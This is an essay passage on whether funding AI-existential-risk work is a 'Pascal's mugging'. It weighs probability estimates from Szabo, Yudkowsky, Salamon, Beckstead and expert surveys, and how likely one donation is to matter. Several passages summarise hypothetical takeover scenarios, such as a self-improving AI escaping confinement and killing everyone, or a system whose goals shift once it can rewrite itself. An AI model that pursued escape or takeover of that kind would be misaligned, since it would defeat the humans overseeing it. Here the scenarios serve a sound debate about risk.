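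Another participant in XiXiDu's thread thought that many criticisms of the institute came from "not being Bayesian enough". Nobody can run a controlled experiment on the far future, so a donor who insists on that kind of evidence will ignore questions about it even if they are the most important ones. This is a fair answer to a demand for proof, but it is less help to someone like Kruel, who was already donating to the institute and wanted to know whether he should. Yudkowsky's advice was to lower the estimate, but he didn't say by how much, and a factor of a million either way would have changed the decision.

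Nick Szabo, a computer scientist, focused on this difficulty in a 2012 essay. He warned against "Pascal's scams", his term for movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with enormous consequences. *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams* (2012), a LessWrong discussion, records that he confirmed he meant singularitarians, the people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence and wanted to prepare for it.

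Szabo's example was a one in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion. A person indifferent to risk should pay up to $1 million for that chance, but only $1 if the odds were one in a billion. In the passage that *Probability* (2013) reprints, Szabo argued that people usually cannot feasibly tell these chances apart, because a low estimate in real life almost always comes from poor evidence and not from a lottery with known odds. He took the term "low-weight probabilities" from James Franklin for estimates that a small amount of new evidence would change substantially. He wrote that new evidence was as likely to multiply such an estimate by some factor as to divide it by the same factor, then added that human imagination and bias made a fall more likely.

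The addition matters more than Szabo suggested. A person who thinks one in 1,000 and one in a billion are equally likely to be the true chance should act on their average, which is about one in 2,000. The billion-dollar prize is then worth about $500,000, still half its value at one in 1,000, so Szabo needs the low figure to be much more likely than the high one.

If new evidence could raise or lower a small estimate by the same factor, anyone whose estimates are consistent has to expect a fall more often than a rise. Suppose a person's estimate is one in a million and new evidence will either multiply or divide it by 100. If both were equally likely, the average of the two later estimates would be about one in 20,000, and the person should have started with that figure. One in a million is the right starting estimate only if the chance of the rise is one in 101 and the chance of the fall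 is 100 in 101. Szabo's complaint is therefore strongest against people who make estimates without allowing for how often further investigation lowers them.

The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* describes one cause of such disappointment, the optimizer's curse. A donor who compares many projects tends to choose one whose value he has overestimated, and the error is likely to be larger when the projects are more speculative. Karnofsky had expressed a related worry mathematically in 2011.

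Defenders of the institute called Szabo's essay a "terrible misrepresentation", because the institute's staff argued that the risks were quite probable. A critic answered that the institute's work would also have to be likely to avert them. Another commenter suggested calling a chance Pascalian if he put it above zero only because his whole picture of the world might be mistaken. He thought heaven and hell were impossible, and gave them only that kind of chance. Nothing in his picture of the world ruled out a group of people preventing an AI disaster, so he did not consider that chance Pascalian even if it was low.

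This useful distinction separates the institute from the stranger with magic powers. Physicists have good reasons for rejecting perpetual motion machines, and nobody had comparable reasons for rejecting research on Friendly AI. But something we have no reason to think impossible could still have a chance of one in ten or one in a billion, so the distinction does not produce an estimate.

By 2014 the phrase had become so vague that Kruel, posting as XiXiDu, asked *What do you mean by Pascal's mugging?* The most popular reply complained that people had started using it for anything with a very low probability and a very high impact, and that this missed the point.

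### Extinction estimates and public policy

More recent critics have complained that probability estimates lack evidence even when they are not especially small. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on forecasts of human extinction from AI. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic and find that none works for these forecasts.

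A forecaster can estimate a probability from similar past cases, as a car insurer does with the accident records of similar drivers. No past case is similar enough to extinction by AI. People have suggested the extinction of animal species and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it. A forecaster could also work from a reliable theory. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to destroy civilisation, but they have observed thousands of small ones and can model how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor see no equivalent model for technological progress and the politics around it.

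That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and people with strong forecasting records spent months trying to persuade one another. Their estimates of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 remained far apart:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
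| Forecasting experts | close to zero | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions would not show which forecaster to believe about a rare risk, because ordinary scoring hardly detects exaggeration of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one, the two disagree about only one event in 100, and then by less than one percentage point. Under a common scoring rule, it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better.

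*A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that numbers are useful even for events with no clear precedent. Words like "negligible" mean different things to different people, whereas probabilities can be compared between people and tracked over time. On Metaculus, the forecast probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that this question was settled within months and that success on it is little evidence that people can forecast extinction.

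The post's other example is more helpful, partly because it contains a mistake. In it, a sceptic puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in 1,000 if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack and a one in 1,000 chance of extinction after it imply at least a one in 100,000 chance of extinction overall, ten times the sceptic's starting figure. Nobody could have noticed this if the sceptic had only said "very unlikely", so the example supports the case for using numbers. It also shows how a floor like Beckstead's can come from judgements about less remote events. But it gives Szabo some support too, since even someone who works with forecasts can get a very small probability wrong by a factor of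 ten.

The 2024 argument applies only partly to donors. Narayanan and Kapoor base it on what governments owe to people whose freedom they restrict, and they accept that forecasts may help private decision-makers. Donors do not have to justify to the public how they give away their own money. The argument also concerns the probability of catastrophe, which even the forecasting experts put at a median of about one in 260. Karnofsky's 2010 definition required an event that seemed very unlikely, and he could not estimate a particular charity's chance of success.

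### Which appeals each charge fits

The charge of relying on tiny chances applies to the supporters Karnofsky described in 2012, who would have given to the institute even if its arguments were weak, and to the estimate of a billion billion lives per dollar. It does not apply to Salamon's calculation, in which no factor was below 30%, or to the institute's formal appeal in 2011, which gave no probability.

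The charge that nobody could estimate the chance has more force against Salamon. Her four probabilities were judgements without data, which was Kruel's complaint about the institute's reasoning in general. But Beckstead's reply is also most useful here. A donor who accepted her division of the benefit could ignore her numbers and ask only whether the four probabilities were at least 8%, 8%, 4% and 3%, the levels at which the institute would roughly match VillageReach. A critic would have to argue that even these minimums were indefensible, which seems hard to do for the first two. It is easier for the last two, which concern whether anyone can build safeguards and whether present work would make the difference. "Safety Culture" is more open to the charge, because its model's result depends on the assumption, for which it offers no evidence, that 100 papers would win over every researcher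 open to argument.

The same weakness appeared when Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) discussed the institute by telephone. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported it, put the probability of dying in an AI disaster "in double digits" and compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Karnofsky answered that none of them knew anything about bombs, and that they might not be able to prepare any useful advice for the bomb squad. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, thought there might be no bomb, or one that looked quite different from what they expected, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. Tallinn replied that intelligence was so obviously explosive that the burden of proof lay with those who said the institute's work could not be useful. His estimate of the danger was far too high for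 a Pascal's mugging, but a donor could not tell from it whether the institute would reduce that danger or add to it.

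## The reply that the probability of catastrophe is not small

Yudkowsky replied that the charge was factually wrong. He agreed with his critics that nobody should act on a minute chance of a huge payoff, but he thought AI was quite likely to destroy humanity. He set out this position in a 2009 post about physics and life extension, a 2011 comment with his probability estimate, and a 2013 essay in which he disowned Pascalian reasoning altogether.

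### Cryonics and the size of the payoff

Yudkowsky's *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* appeared on Hanson's blog on 18 March 2009, about half a year before Salamon's talk. Over lunch, Yudkowsky had said that physics might allow humanity an infinite future, and that missing such a future would outweigh every finite mistake. Somebody asked whether this was a form of Pascal's Wager. In the post, Yudkowsky replied that people had begun to use the name for any argument with a big payoff, without checking whether the probability was small.

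Yudkowsky's main example was cryonics, the practice of storing a dead person's body or brain at very low temperature in the hope that future medicine can revive them. A supporter says it might add a thousand years to a person's life. The listener notices the large payoff, remembers that Pascal's argument works however small the probability is, and concludes that the probability must be tiny. That doesn't follow, because the size of the payoff is no evidence about whether freezing preserves memories. Yudkowsky thought existing neuroscience would lead one to expect revival if memories are stored as scientists think, no disaster strikes the storage company and technology keeps advancing.

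A 5% chance that cryonics will give someone a thousand more years comes to 50 expected years, which might justify a modest fee. At one in a billion, it comes to about half a minute. So cryonics is worth buying only if the probability is reasonable, whereas Pascal's argument requires only a probability above zero. Three people discussing Yudkowsky's later essay treated the probability as something that could change their decision. One reader multiplied estimates of 95%, 80%, 30% and 20% for the steps involved and got about 5%. That reader signed up at $20 a month, but would have waited to become richer if the price had been ten times higher. Another pointed out that the list omitted the chance of dying in a way that allows good preservation. The third thought that sudden or destructive deaths made up more than half of deaths at his age, which would cut the 5% to about 2%.

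Yudkowsky's account of what is wrong with the Wager itself is less convincing. He blamed the tiny probability of the Christian God and the equally tiny probabilities of opposite payoffs, such as a Muslim God who punishes Christians. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pascal held that reason cannot settle whether God exists and compared the question to a coin toss, so his argument never relied on a low probability. When LessWrong reran the post in 2013, a reader objected in *SEQ RERUN: The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy* that the enormous payoff was the problem, because it overwhelms every other consideration. A second reader blamed the neglect of rival gods.

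A better test seems to be whether an argument's conclusion would still hold however far the probability fell, as Pascal's would and the cryonics customer's would not.

Some advocates of cryonics do argue as Pascal did. According to the Prindle Institute's *The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation*, many of them say that even a minute chance of revival is infinitely preferable to the certain death that comes with burial or cremation. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that people who compared his arguments to the Wager had misunderstood which argument he was making.

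### Yudkowsky's figure of more than 10%

Yudkowsky estimated the risk of catastrophe from AI in 2011, while arguing with the novelist Greg Egan on the blog of John Baez, a mathematical physicist. Baez had posted on 24 April about how best to help the world. *What To Do*, a LessWrong thread about the post, records that Baez seemed to prefer his own environmental project, Azimuth, to working on or supporting Friendly AI. Yudkowsky wrote that he did not think the odds of "us being wiped out by badly done AI" were small: "I think they're easily larger than 10%."

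He also wrote that if somebody could make a qualitative case that the probability was below about 1%, AI would probably be the wrong use of additional resources, and other neglected dangers, such as nanotechnology, would deserve them more. In that case, he wrote, "we'll drop the AI business from consideration" until people have dealt with everything more realistic.

Yudkowsky named a probability at which he would stop, a concession a mugger could never make. That probability was not especially small, since a 1% chance of killing 7 billion people amounts to 70 million expected deaths. He was comparing AI with other threats to humanity and assuming that some of them were likelier than 1%.

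Such a comparison, however, also depends on how much the money would reduce each risk. Suppose AI has a 0.5% chance of destroying humanity, and $1 million of research would remove a hundredth of that risk. Suppose nanotechnology has a 5% chance, but the same money would remove only a ten-thousandth of it. The money would then have a 1 in 20,000 chance of preventing extinction if spent on AI, and a 1 in 200,000 chance if spent on nanotechnology. A donor following Yudkowsky's 1% rule would choose nanotechnology, the worse project.

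Yudkowsky's comment gave no calculation for the 10%. A LessWrong reader asked for one, even if it showed only that the probability was at least 1%, and asked by what date the disaster was supposed to happen. Another reader tried to supply the reasoning. He argued that if humanity survived long enough, somebody would write a program as intelligent as a person, and the program would improve itself until nobody could predict its actions. He thought it could then escape any confinement and kill everyone if it wanted to. He found it hard to imagine a rational person getting a total probability below 12%.

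Getting an estimate below 12% isn't hard. Four steps at 59% each multiply to about 12%, but four steps at 30% each multiply to 0.8%, which is under Yudkowsky's cut-off. The reader gave no reason to prefer the first set of numbers.

Egan complained in the same dispute that plenty of people thought their ideas were of Earth-shattering importance and expected everyone else either to follow them or to spend their lives refuting them. Yudkowsky said he was not trying to shift the burden of proof. But his offer to drop AI required somebody else to argue that the probability was lower than a figure he had not argued for himself. Critics who objected to an unquantified probability could make the same complaint about 10% as about one in a billion.

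Yudkowsky later applied his standard to the calculation in Salamon's talk. A critic had told him that it relied on a one in 2,000 chance, which was actually steven0461's figure for the effect of doubling the institute's budget for a year. Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk if it gave Friendly AI no more than a one in 2,000 chance of saving the world. He then looked through the video and found the 7% figure. He did not necessarily agree with it, but said that sane people act on 7% chances of large payoffs, for instance when they start Internet companies. He suspected that Salamon had chosen some of her probabilities to sound reasonable. He thought the chance that anyone ever builds AI should be higher than 80%, and that a 20% chance of surviving an AI without safeguards seemed generous.

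### Fermi's "remote possibility"

Yudkowsky's fullest statement, *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* (2013), begins with an episode from the early history of nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard had realised that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible and wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously. Fermi told their colleague Isidor Rabi that it was a "remote possibility". When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

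Yudkowsky concluded from the story that Fermi should have given a higher number, though it looks like a success for multiplying a low probability by a high stake. As far as he knew, nothing in physics made a chain reaction unlikely. Existing knowledge pointed to one, and physicists would have had to discover a new fact to rule it out. He suspected that Fermi had made up the ten per cent, and that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he would have said one per cent or one in 10,000 so that people would leave him alone.

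The "half-rational" person in the title refuses to act on tiny probabilities but keeps the habits of thought that make the probability of almost every large danger look tiny. Yudkowsky described several of these habits. A sceptic can multiply the probabilities of all the things that must go right for a project to matter, without counting any alternative routes to the same result. A sceptic can also class Szilard with people who think the fate of the world depends on them, or stress that no experiment has yet demonstrated a chain reaction. Someone who reasons like this and also ignores small probabilities will never respond to a real emergency. Yudkowsky therefore rejected any rule about high-stakes claims that would doom a planet actually in danger.

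The example is weaker than it looks, because Yudkowsky picked a case in which the alarming possibility turned out to be real. If Fermi was good at judging such things, one in ten of the possibilities he rated at ten per cent would have come true, and those are the ones historians write about. To show that scientists' estimates are generally too low, Yudkowsky also needed to count the warnings that came to nothing. His test of rules has a similar gap, since it includes the harm from ignoring a true alarm but not the effort wasted on false ones. If 1,000 people each warn of a different catastrophe and one of them is right, believing them all means spreading the available effort over 1,000 projects, 999 of them unnecessary. Yudkowsky thought that a competent person could tell himself apart from the cranks, but a donor has to judge from outside, which is harder.

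The comparison with AI also assumes part of what it is meant to prove. Szilard could appeal to established physics, but Yudkowsky's critics did not accept that established computer science naturally led to the prediction that a machine would escape control and kill everyone. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life*, a critic's farewell to the site, argues that we should first ask how uncertain a calculated probability is. If it is too uncertain, the essay says, the data support no conclusion, and we need to build models and test them. This standard would rule out Yudkowsky's 10% as well as a sceptic's one in a million. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that donors must still decide what to do with their money before the tests are complete.

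### Whether a likelier cause must exist

Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky wrote that he would "abjure, refute, and disclaim all forms of Pascalian reasoning" about existential risk. He argued on practical grounds that humanity could soon have advanced biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology, brain-computer interfaces, ways of enhancing human intelligence, and AI. If one of these has only a tiny chance of deciding humanity's fate, he reasoned, something else ought to have a larger chance of an equally huge effect, and people should worry about that instead.

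He gave some idea of what he meant by tiny. In the essay, he said that anyone who plans a life around a one in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff is almost certain to fail. In the comments, he wrote that he was usually happy to ignore a one-off probability of 0.1%. He thought 10% was much too high to ignore in a major strategic decision, although he would be uncomfortable building his life around it. His own 2011 estimate for AI was "easily larger than 10%", which was not far above the level at which he would have started to feel uneasy.

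The argument implies that donors should look elsewhere if the probability of an AI catastrophe is low, but it does not show that the probability is high. Someone who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the risk from engineered diseases at one in 1,000 can accept everything Yudkowsky says here and, by his reasoning, give the money to biosecurity instead of the institute he co-founded.

The argument also does not establish that a likelier cause exists. Five powerful technologies are five candidates, but each could have only a one in 10,000 chance of ending humanity. Even a likelier danger might already have plenty of funding, or there might be nothing useful to do about it. Yudkowsky wrote elsewhere that if no existing project had a better than one in 2,000 chance of saving the world, people ought to start one that did. But such a project may not be possible, and if every available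 project had a smaller chance, his rule would give a donor no reason to support any of them, even though the expected number of lives saved could still be very large.

The essay does separate Yudkowsky from the supporters Karnofsky complained about. He agreed with his critics that donors should not act on tiny chances of success, and disagreed only about how large the chances were. He distinguished the chance that a whole effort succeeds from the much smaller chance that a single gift matters.

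### Current estimates

Surveys of experts on AI risk were rare when Yudkowsky gave his figure. Müller and Bostrom ran one in 2012 and 2013, during the dispute over the institute, and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving by about 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

The largest regular survey since then is by AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian report on the results, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies (10%) and analysed 1,580 of them after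 removing people it had invited by mistake.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the wording of the main question from the 2023 survey round, which was about the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In the new round, the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined the answers to three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance and 26% at least 25%.

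The doubling of the median makes the increase look larger than it was. Only 51% of the combined group chose 10% or more, so the median would have fallen below 10% if two in every hundred respondents had picked a lower figure. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. Still, it would be hard to say that these researchers consider the danger minute.

Their answers are less informative about how large the danger is. The question has no deadline, and it includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs. The survey also produced inconsistent answers about timing. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap, and people whose answers depend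 so much on wording may not have firm views about extinction either.

Selection is another problem. If none of the researchers who ignored the invitation would have given a figure as high as 10%, the true share who would do so is about 5%, not 51%. That assumption is extreme, and there is also some bias the other way, because staff at the leading AI companies publish less in these venues and are probably under-represented. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's lead researcher argues that misunderstandings have made people underrate its robustness. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the framing of the 2023 question exaggerated the danger. Answers can also depend heavily on who is asked. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a similar question with a mean probability of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' figure, although the organisers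 had changed the wording slightly.

Other estimates concern different outcomes and dates. *AI Reference Classes* (Freitas Groff, 2023) tried to estimate the risk by comparing AI with things that have already happened, such as the effects of human intelligence and of corporations. Depending on how these comparisons were combined, the chance of human extinction by 2070 ranged from one in 10,000 to one in six. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Dario Amodei had told Karnofsky and Tallinn in 2011 that there might be no bomb to defuse, but by 2025 he was the head of Anthropic and saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that figure and also that Elon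 Musk has put the risk as high as 20%.

| Source of estimate | Outcome | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 (Portfolio) | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 3% |
| Forecasting experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction | 2100 | Median 0.38% |
| Comparisons with past cases (Freitas Groff) | Extinction | 2070 | 0.01% to about 17% |
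| Hubinger (Los Angeles Times) | Extinction | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Amodei (Axios) | Things go "really, really badly" | None | 25% |

Freitas Groff concluded that the risk was not a case of Pascal's mugging, but that most of the comparisons did not support a chance of doom above 50%. That seems a fair description of the table. But the forecasting experts' median of 0.38% is below the 1% at which Yudkowsky said he would turn to other risks. He set no deadline for the catastrophe, so a forecaster who expected most of the danger after 2100 could still have agreed with him. A donor who trusted the forecasters and expected little danger after 2100 should, by his rule, have turned to other threats.

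The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, has continued to question experts and forecasters, and in late spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on the subject, concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are still worryingly high. Answers to the institute's question are not directly comparable with the AI Impacts median, because a disaster could kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction, and people could lose control of their future without anyone dying.

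We also can't infer what researchers want to do from their concern about extinction. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a faster pace than the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced AI development. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. A person can consistently give extinction a 10% chance and worry more about something else from day to day, but the result suggests that the probability people give in a survey may have little influence on their priorities.

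### How the institute argues now

Yudkowsky now publicly treats the probability of catastrophe as far higher than 10%. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to the training of large new AI systems, with no exceptions for governments or militaries, and said the technology would kill everyone on Earth. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, now the institute's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The "it" in the book's title is an AI far more capable than people, built with anything like present methods.

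IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* summarises the book's case that nothing stops machine intelligence from rising past the human level, and that developers "grow" modern AI systems through training and cannot inspect the plans inside them. In the book's account, the goals developers aim for in training will no longer be the ones that matter once a system can rewrite itself. The book does not multiply a small chance by a large loss. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Soares calls the death of everyone on the planet "the most likely outcome".

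The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, also cites other people's probabilities. Its page *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios* quotes Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind. When an interviewer asked her in 2023 for the probability that she would die from AI before 2100, she said "off the top of my head" that it was something like 20%. Such quotations help answer the accusation that only the institute believes in the danger. Soares told The Spectator that 10 or 15 years ago people considered it "weird" to talk about AI safety, but that they no longer do. However, the worried experts quoted on a campaigning website are not a representative sample of expert opinion, and Krakovna's wording does not suggest a careful calculation.

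A very high probability of catastrophe can leave little chance that prevention will work. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers, lists an estimate of 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. If this figure already allows for all the efforts to prevent a catastrophe, those efforts together can be responsible for at most the remaining 0.1%. Yudkowsky said he usually ignored chances of that size. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a Secular Solstice speech from the community around LessWrong, makes the point to people who already expect disaster. It argues that if the odds of success are tiny, appealing to how wonderful the future could be is another Pascalian fallacy.

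Yudkowsky and Soares can partly escape this objection because their claim is conditional. They think everyone will almost certainly die *if* somebody builds the machine, which leaves open a reasonable chance that governments will stop anyone from building it. Suppose disaster is 99% likely if somebody builds it, and there is a one in five chance of a lasting worldwide ban. Humanity's chance of survival is then about 21%, nearly all of it because of the ban. The one in five is invented for the example, and a donor who doubts that governments would agree to a ban could put it far lower. The argument for giving would then depend on a tiny chance of political success, however certain the technical danger was.

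### What a higher probability changes

People still apply the label to AI risk, even at probabilities that Yudkowsky would have considered substantial. In one online discussion among programmers, a participant joked that the inventors of Pascal's mugging had gone on to mug half the world with it. Another said that a 1% chance of human extinction was exactly what the term described. One essayist, who put the risk within ten years at about 1%, objected that about 1% of people in the United States are in prison or jail, and nobody finds that number too small to think about. The objection seems right. Someone who learned that a flight had a 1% chance of crashing would not board it, even though far fewer than trillions of lives would be at stake.

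A reader of the essay replied that the objection addressed the wrong probability. In arguments about the far future, the reader said, the doubtful probability is the chance that enormous numbers of people will ever live, and a high risk of extinction lowers that chance. This is correct, but the effect is modest for most of the estimates above. Raising the probability of extinction from 10% to 50% cuts the chance of a long future from 90% to 50%, so the expected number of future people falls by less than half.

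The complaint about missing evidence holds up much better. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable so that they do not become like religious arguments. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) states that there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped make modern AI possible, said in September 2026 that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable, but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it". A donor can agree with both parts of Hinton's statement, the second of which resembles Karnofsky's 2010 complaint about the institute.

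Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a deadly virus requires many steps to go right in the right order, and that the process fails if one is out of place. This is a good reason to give that route to extinction a low probability. But Yudkowsky's warning about lists of necessary steps applies here too, because Hinton thinks an AI would have countless other ways to kill people. Ten independent routes with a 1% chance each would give a total of almost 10%, but nobody knows how many routes there are, whether they are independent or how likely each one is.

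Even a reliable figure for the danger would settle less than one might expect about donations. Changing only the 64% chance of catastrophe in Salamon's calculation gives these results:

| Chance of catastrophe without safeguards | Lives per dollar | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 | $0.08 |
| 64% (Salamon) | 8 | $0.125 |
| 10% (AI researchers' median) | 1.25 | $0.80 |
| 0.38% (forecasting experts' median) | 0.05 | $21 |

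The survey figures describe slightly different events from Salamon's, so the comparison is rough. But her estimate would be only about one and a half times larger if disaster were certain, and under the forecasting experts' figure, a gift to the institute would still be almost 50 times as cost-effective as one to VillageReach. Someone who rejects her conclusion probably has to dispute her assumptions about safeguards, current work or funding, which a survey about the probability of extinction doesn't cover.

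## The small chance that one gift makes the difference

Even if the probability that AI destroys humanity is 10% or 50%, the chance that one donor's gift prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise happen can be below one in a million. Some defenders of work on existential risk answered that voters face similar odds of changing the outcome of an election, and that nobody accuses them of falling for a mugging.

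### Two different probabilities

In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, Thornley (2026) uses a story to separate the probability of catastrophe (the "p(doom)" of the title) from the probability that one gift prevents it. God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads in return for your wallet. You think the chance that he can do it is one in a "bajillion", but he reminds you that the coin will decide the fate of 10 bajillion people. When you say this sounds like a Pascal's mugging, he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%.

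The stranger's answer is true, but it gives you no reason to pay him. A donor to AI safety is in a better position than the stranger's victim, but one gift still has a far smaller effect than the whole research effort. Suppose that $100 million of research would remove a tenth of the risk from AI, and that every dollar contributes equally. A $1,000 gift would then supply 1/100,000 of the effort and remove a millionth of the risk.

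| Probability of catastrophe | Risk removed by $100 million | Chance that $1,000 makes the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 percentage point | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 5 percentage points | 1 in 2 million |
| 100% | 10 percentage points | 1 in 1 million |

Even if doom were certain, the donor's chance of making the difference would be no more than one in a million. The gift could still be a bargain, since a one in 10 million chance of saving 7 billion people equals 700 expected lives. But that assumes the research removes a tenth of the risk.

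People often confuse the whole field's chance of success with the chance that one gift makes the difference. Issawiki's *Pascal's mugging and AI safety* gives what it calls the standard reply to the charge, that the chance of reducing the risk from AI is closer to 1% than to something astronomically small. That figure might be right for the whole field, but an ordinary donor must add less.

One reader defended the people Thornley was criticising. The reader said that when these people answer the charge by saying the risk is high, they are usually arguing about what society should do, and they assume that society could greatly reduce the risk if it tried. That seems right for a government, but a person deciding where to send $1,000 can't assume that their donation would greatly reduce the risk.

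Thornley still thinks that an individual's chance of averting a catastrophe is high enough, partly because his readers are "at most like 4 degrees of separation" from presidents and the heads of AI companies. That closeness is weak evidence. If a message has to persuade four people in turn, with a 1% chance each time, its chance of getting through is one in 100 million. Plenty of people with the opposite message are also just as close.

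### Beckstead's comparison with voting

Beckstead had already tried to show that a chance this small can be worth taking. In August 2010, in an exchange with Karnofsky in the comments on GiveWell's blog, he argued that the odds look so low largely because reducing existential risk is a collective action problem, in which so many people share the task that no one person is likely to decide the result. He compared it to voting, fighting in a just war and limiting one's carbon emissions. He wrote that it is often reasonable to cooperate if the group's action does well on average.

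His argument about voting runs as follows:

1. In some swing states, one vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election. A voter may have better things to do, but voting in an important election is not like paying a mugger.
2. Cutting existential risk by 1% would be more important than a good election result. Counting only people already alive, it would save 70 million expected lives.
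3. An effort with a 1 in 10 million chance of achieving that cut is therefore not a mugging either.
4. Multiplying the two figures gives a reduction in risk of one in a billion, or about seven expected lives.

Beckstead said this "suggests, but does not show" that very small chances can be worth paying for. He could not prove that anyone was able to reduce existential risk by one in a billion, but he believed that a lifetime of effective donations could do so.

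Salamon's estimate of eight lives per dollar credits every single dollar with slightly more than that. The gap between the two is enormous for anyone who gives a substantial amount:

| Lifetime giving | Lives at Beckstead's one in a billion | Lives at Salamon's eight per dollar | Lives through VillageReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 7 | 800,000 | about 100 |
| $1 million | 7 | 8 million | about 1,000 |

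Salamon's figure is about 114,000 times higher for the first donor and 1.1 million times higher for the second. Beckstead gave one in a billion as a reduction he found believable, and the true effect could be much larger. But if that is the whole effect, both donors would save far more of the people now alive by giving to VillageReach. Beckstead allowed for this when he wrote that other things might have a higher expected return. So even if a gift isn't a Pascal's mugging, it can still be a poor way to save lives, unless the donor also counts people not yet born.

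Beckstead pointed out a weakness in his own comparison with voting. A voter can expect many others to vote, but few people were likely to cooperate in reducing existential risk. He did think there was more room to influence how many cooperated. If that difference in numbers matters, he wrote, people who worry about existential risk are "possibly being mugged".

A gift can matter more or less when few other people are giving. Early gifts are wasted if making AI safe takes a huge programme that nobody else will fund, but they are worth the most if the first researchers find the easiest improvements. For example, if each doubling of all the money ever spent removes one percentage point of risk, another $1,000 has about a one in 69,000 chance of making the difference when the field has spent $1 million, and about a one in 69 million chance when it has spent $1 billion. A donor in 2010 might reasonably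 have hoped for the higher chance, but would have had little evidence about which pattern the research would follow.

Steinhardt raised a related doubt in a 2011 exchange with Paul Christiano, who later worked on AI safety at OpenAI. The case felt different to Steinhardt if all such work combined could cut the risk by only about 1%. His reaction makes sense because a serious candidate's supporters have a good chance of winning together, and each supporter's chance is tiny only because there are so many of them. If everyone working on AI safety has a 1% chance between them, they will probably change nothing even if they all do their part. But a 1% chance of saving 7 billion people is far higher than the chances in a Pascal's mugging, and Beckstead had used the same 1% in his example.

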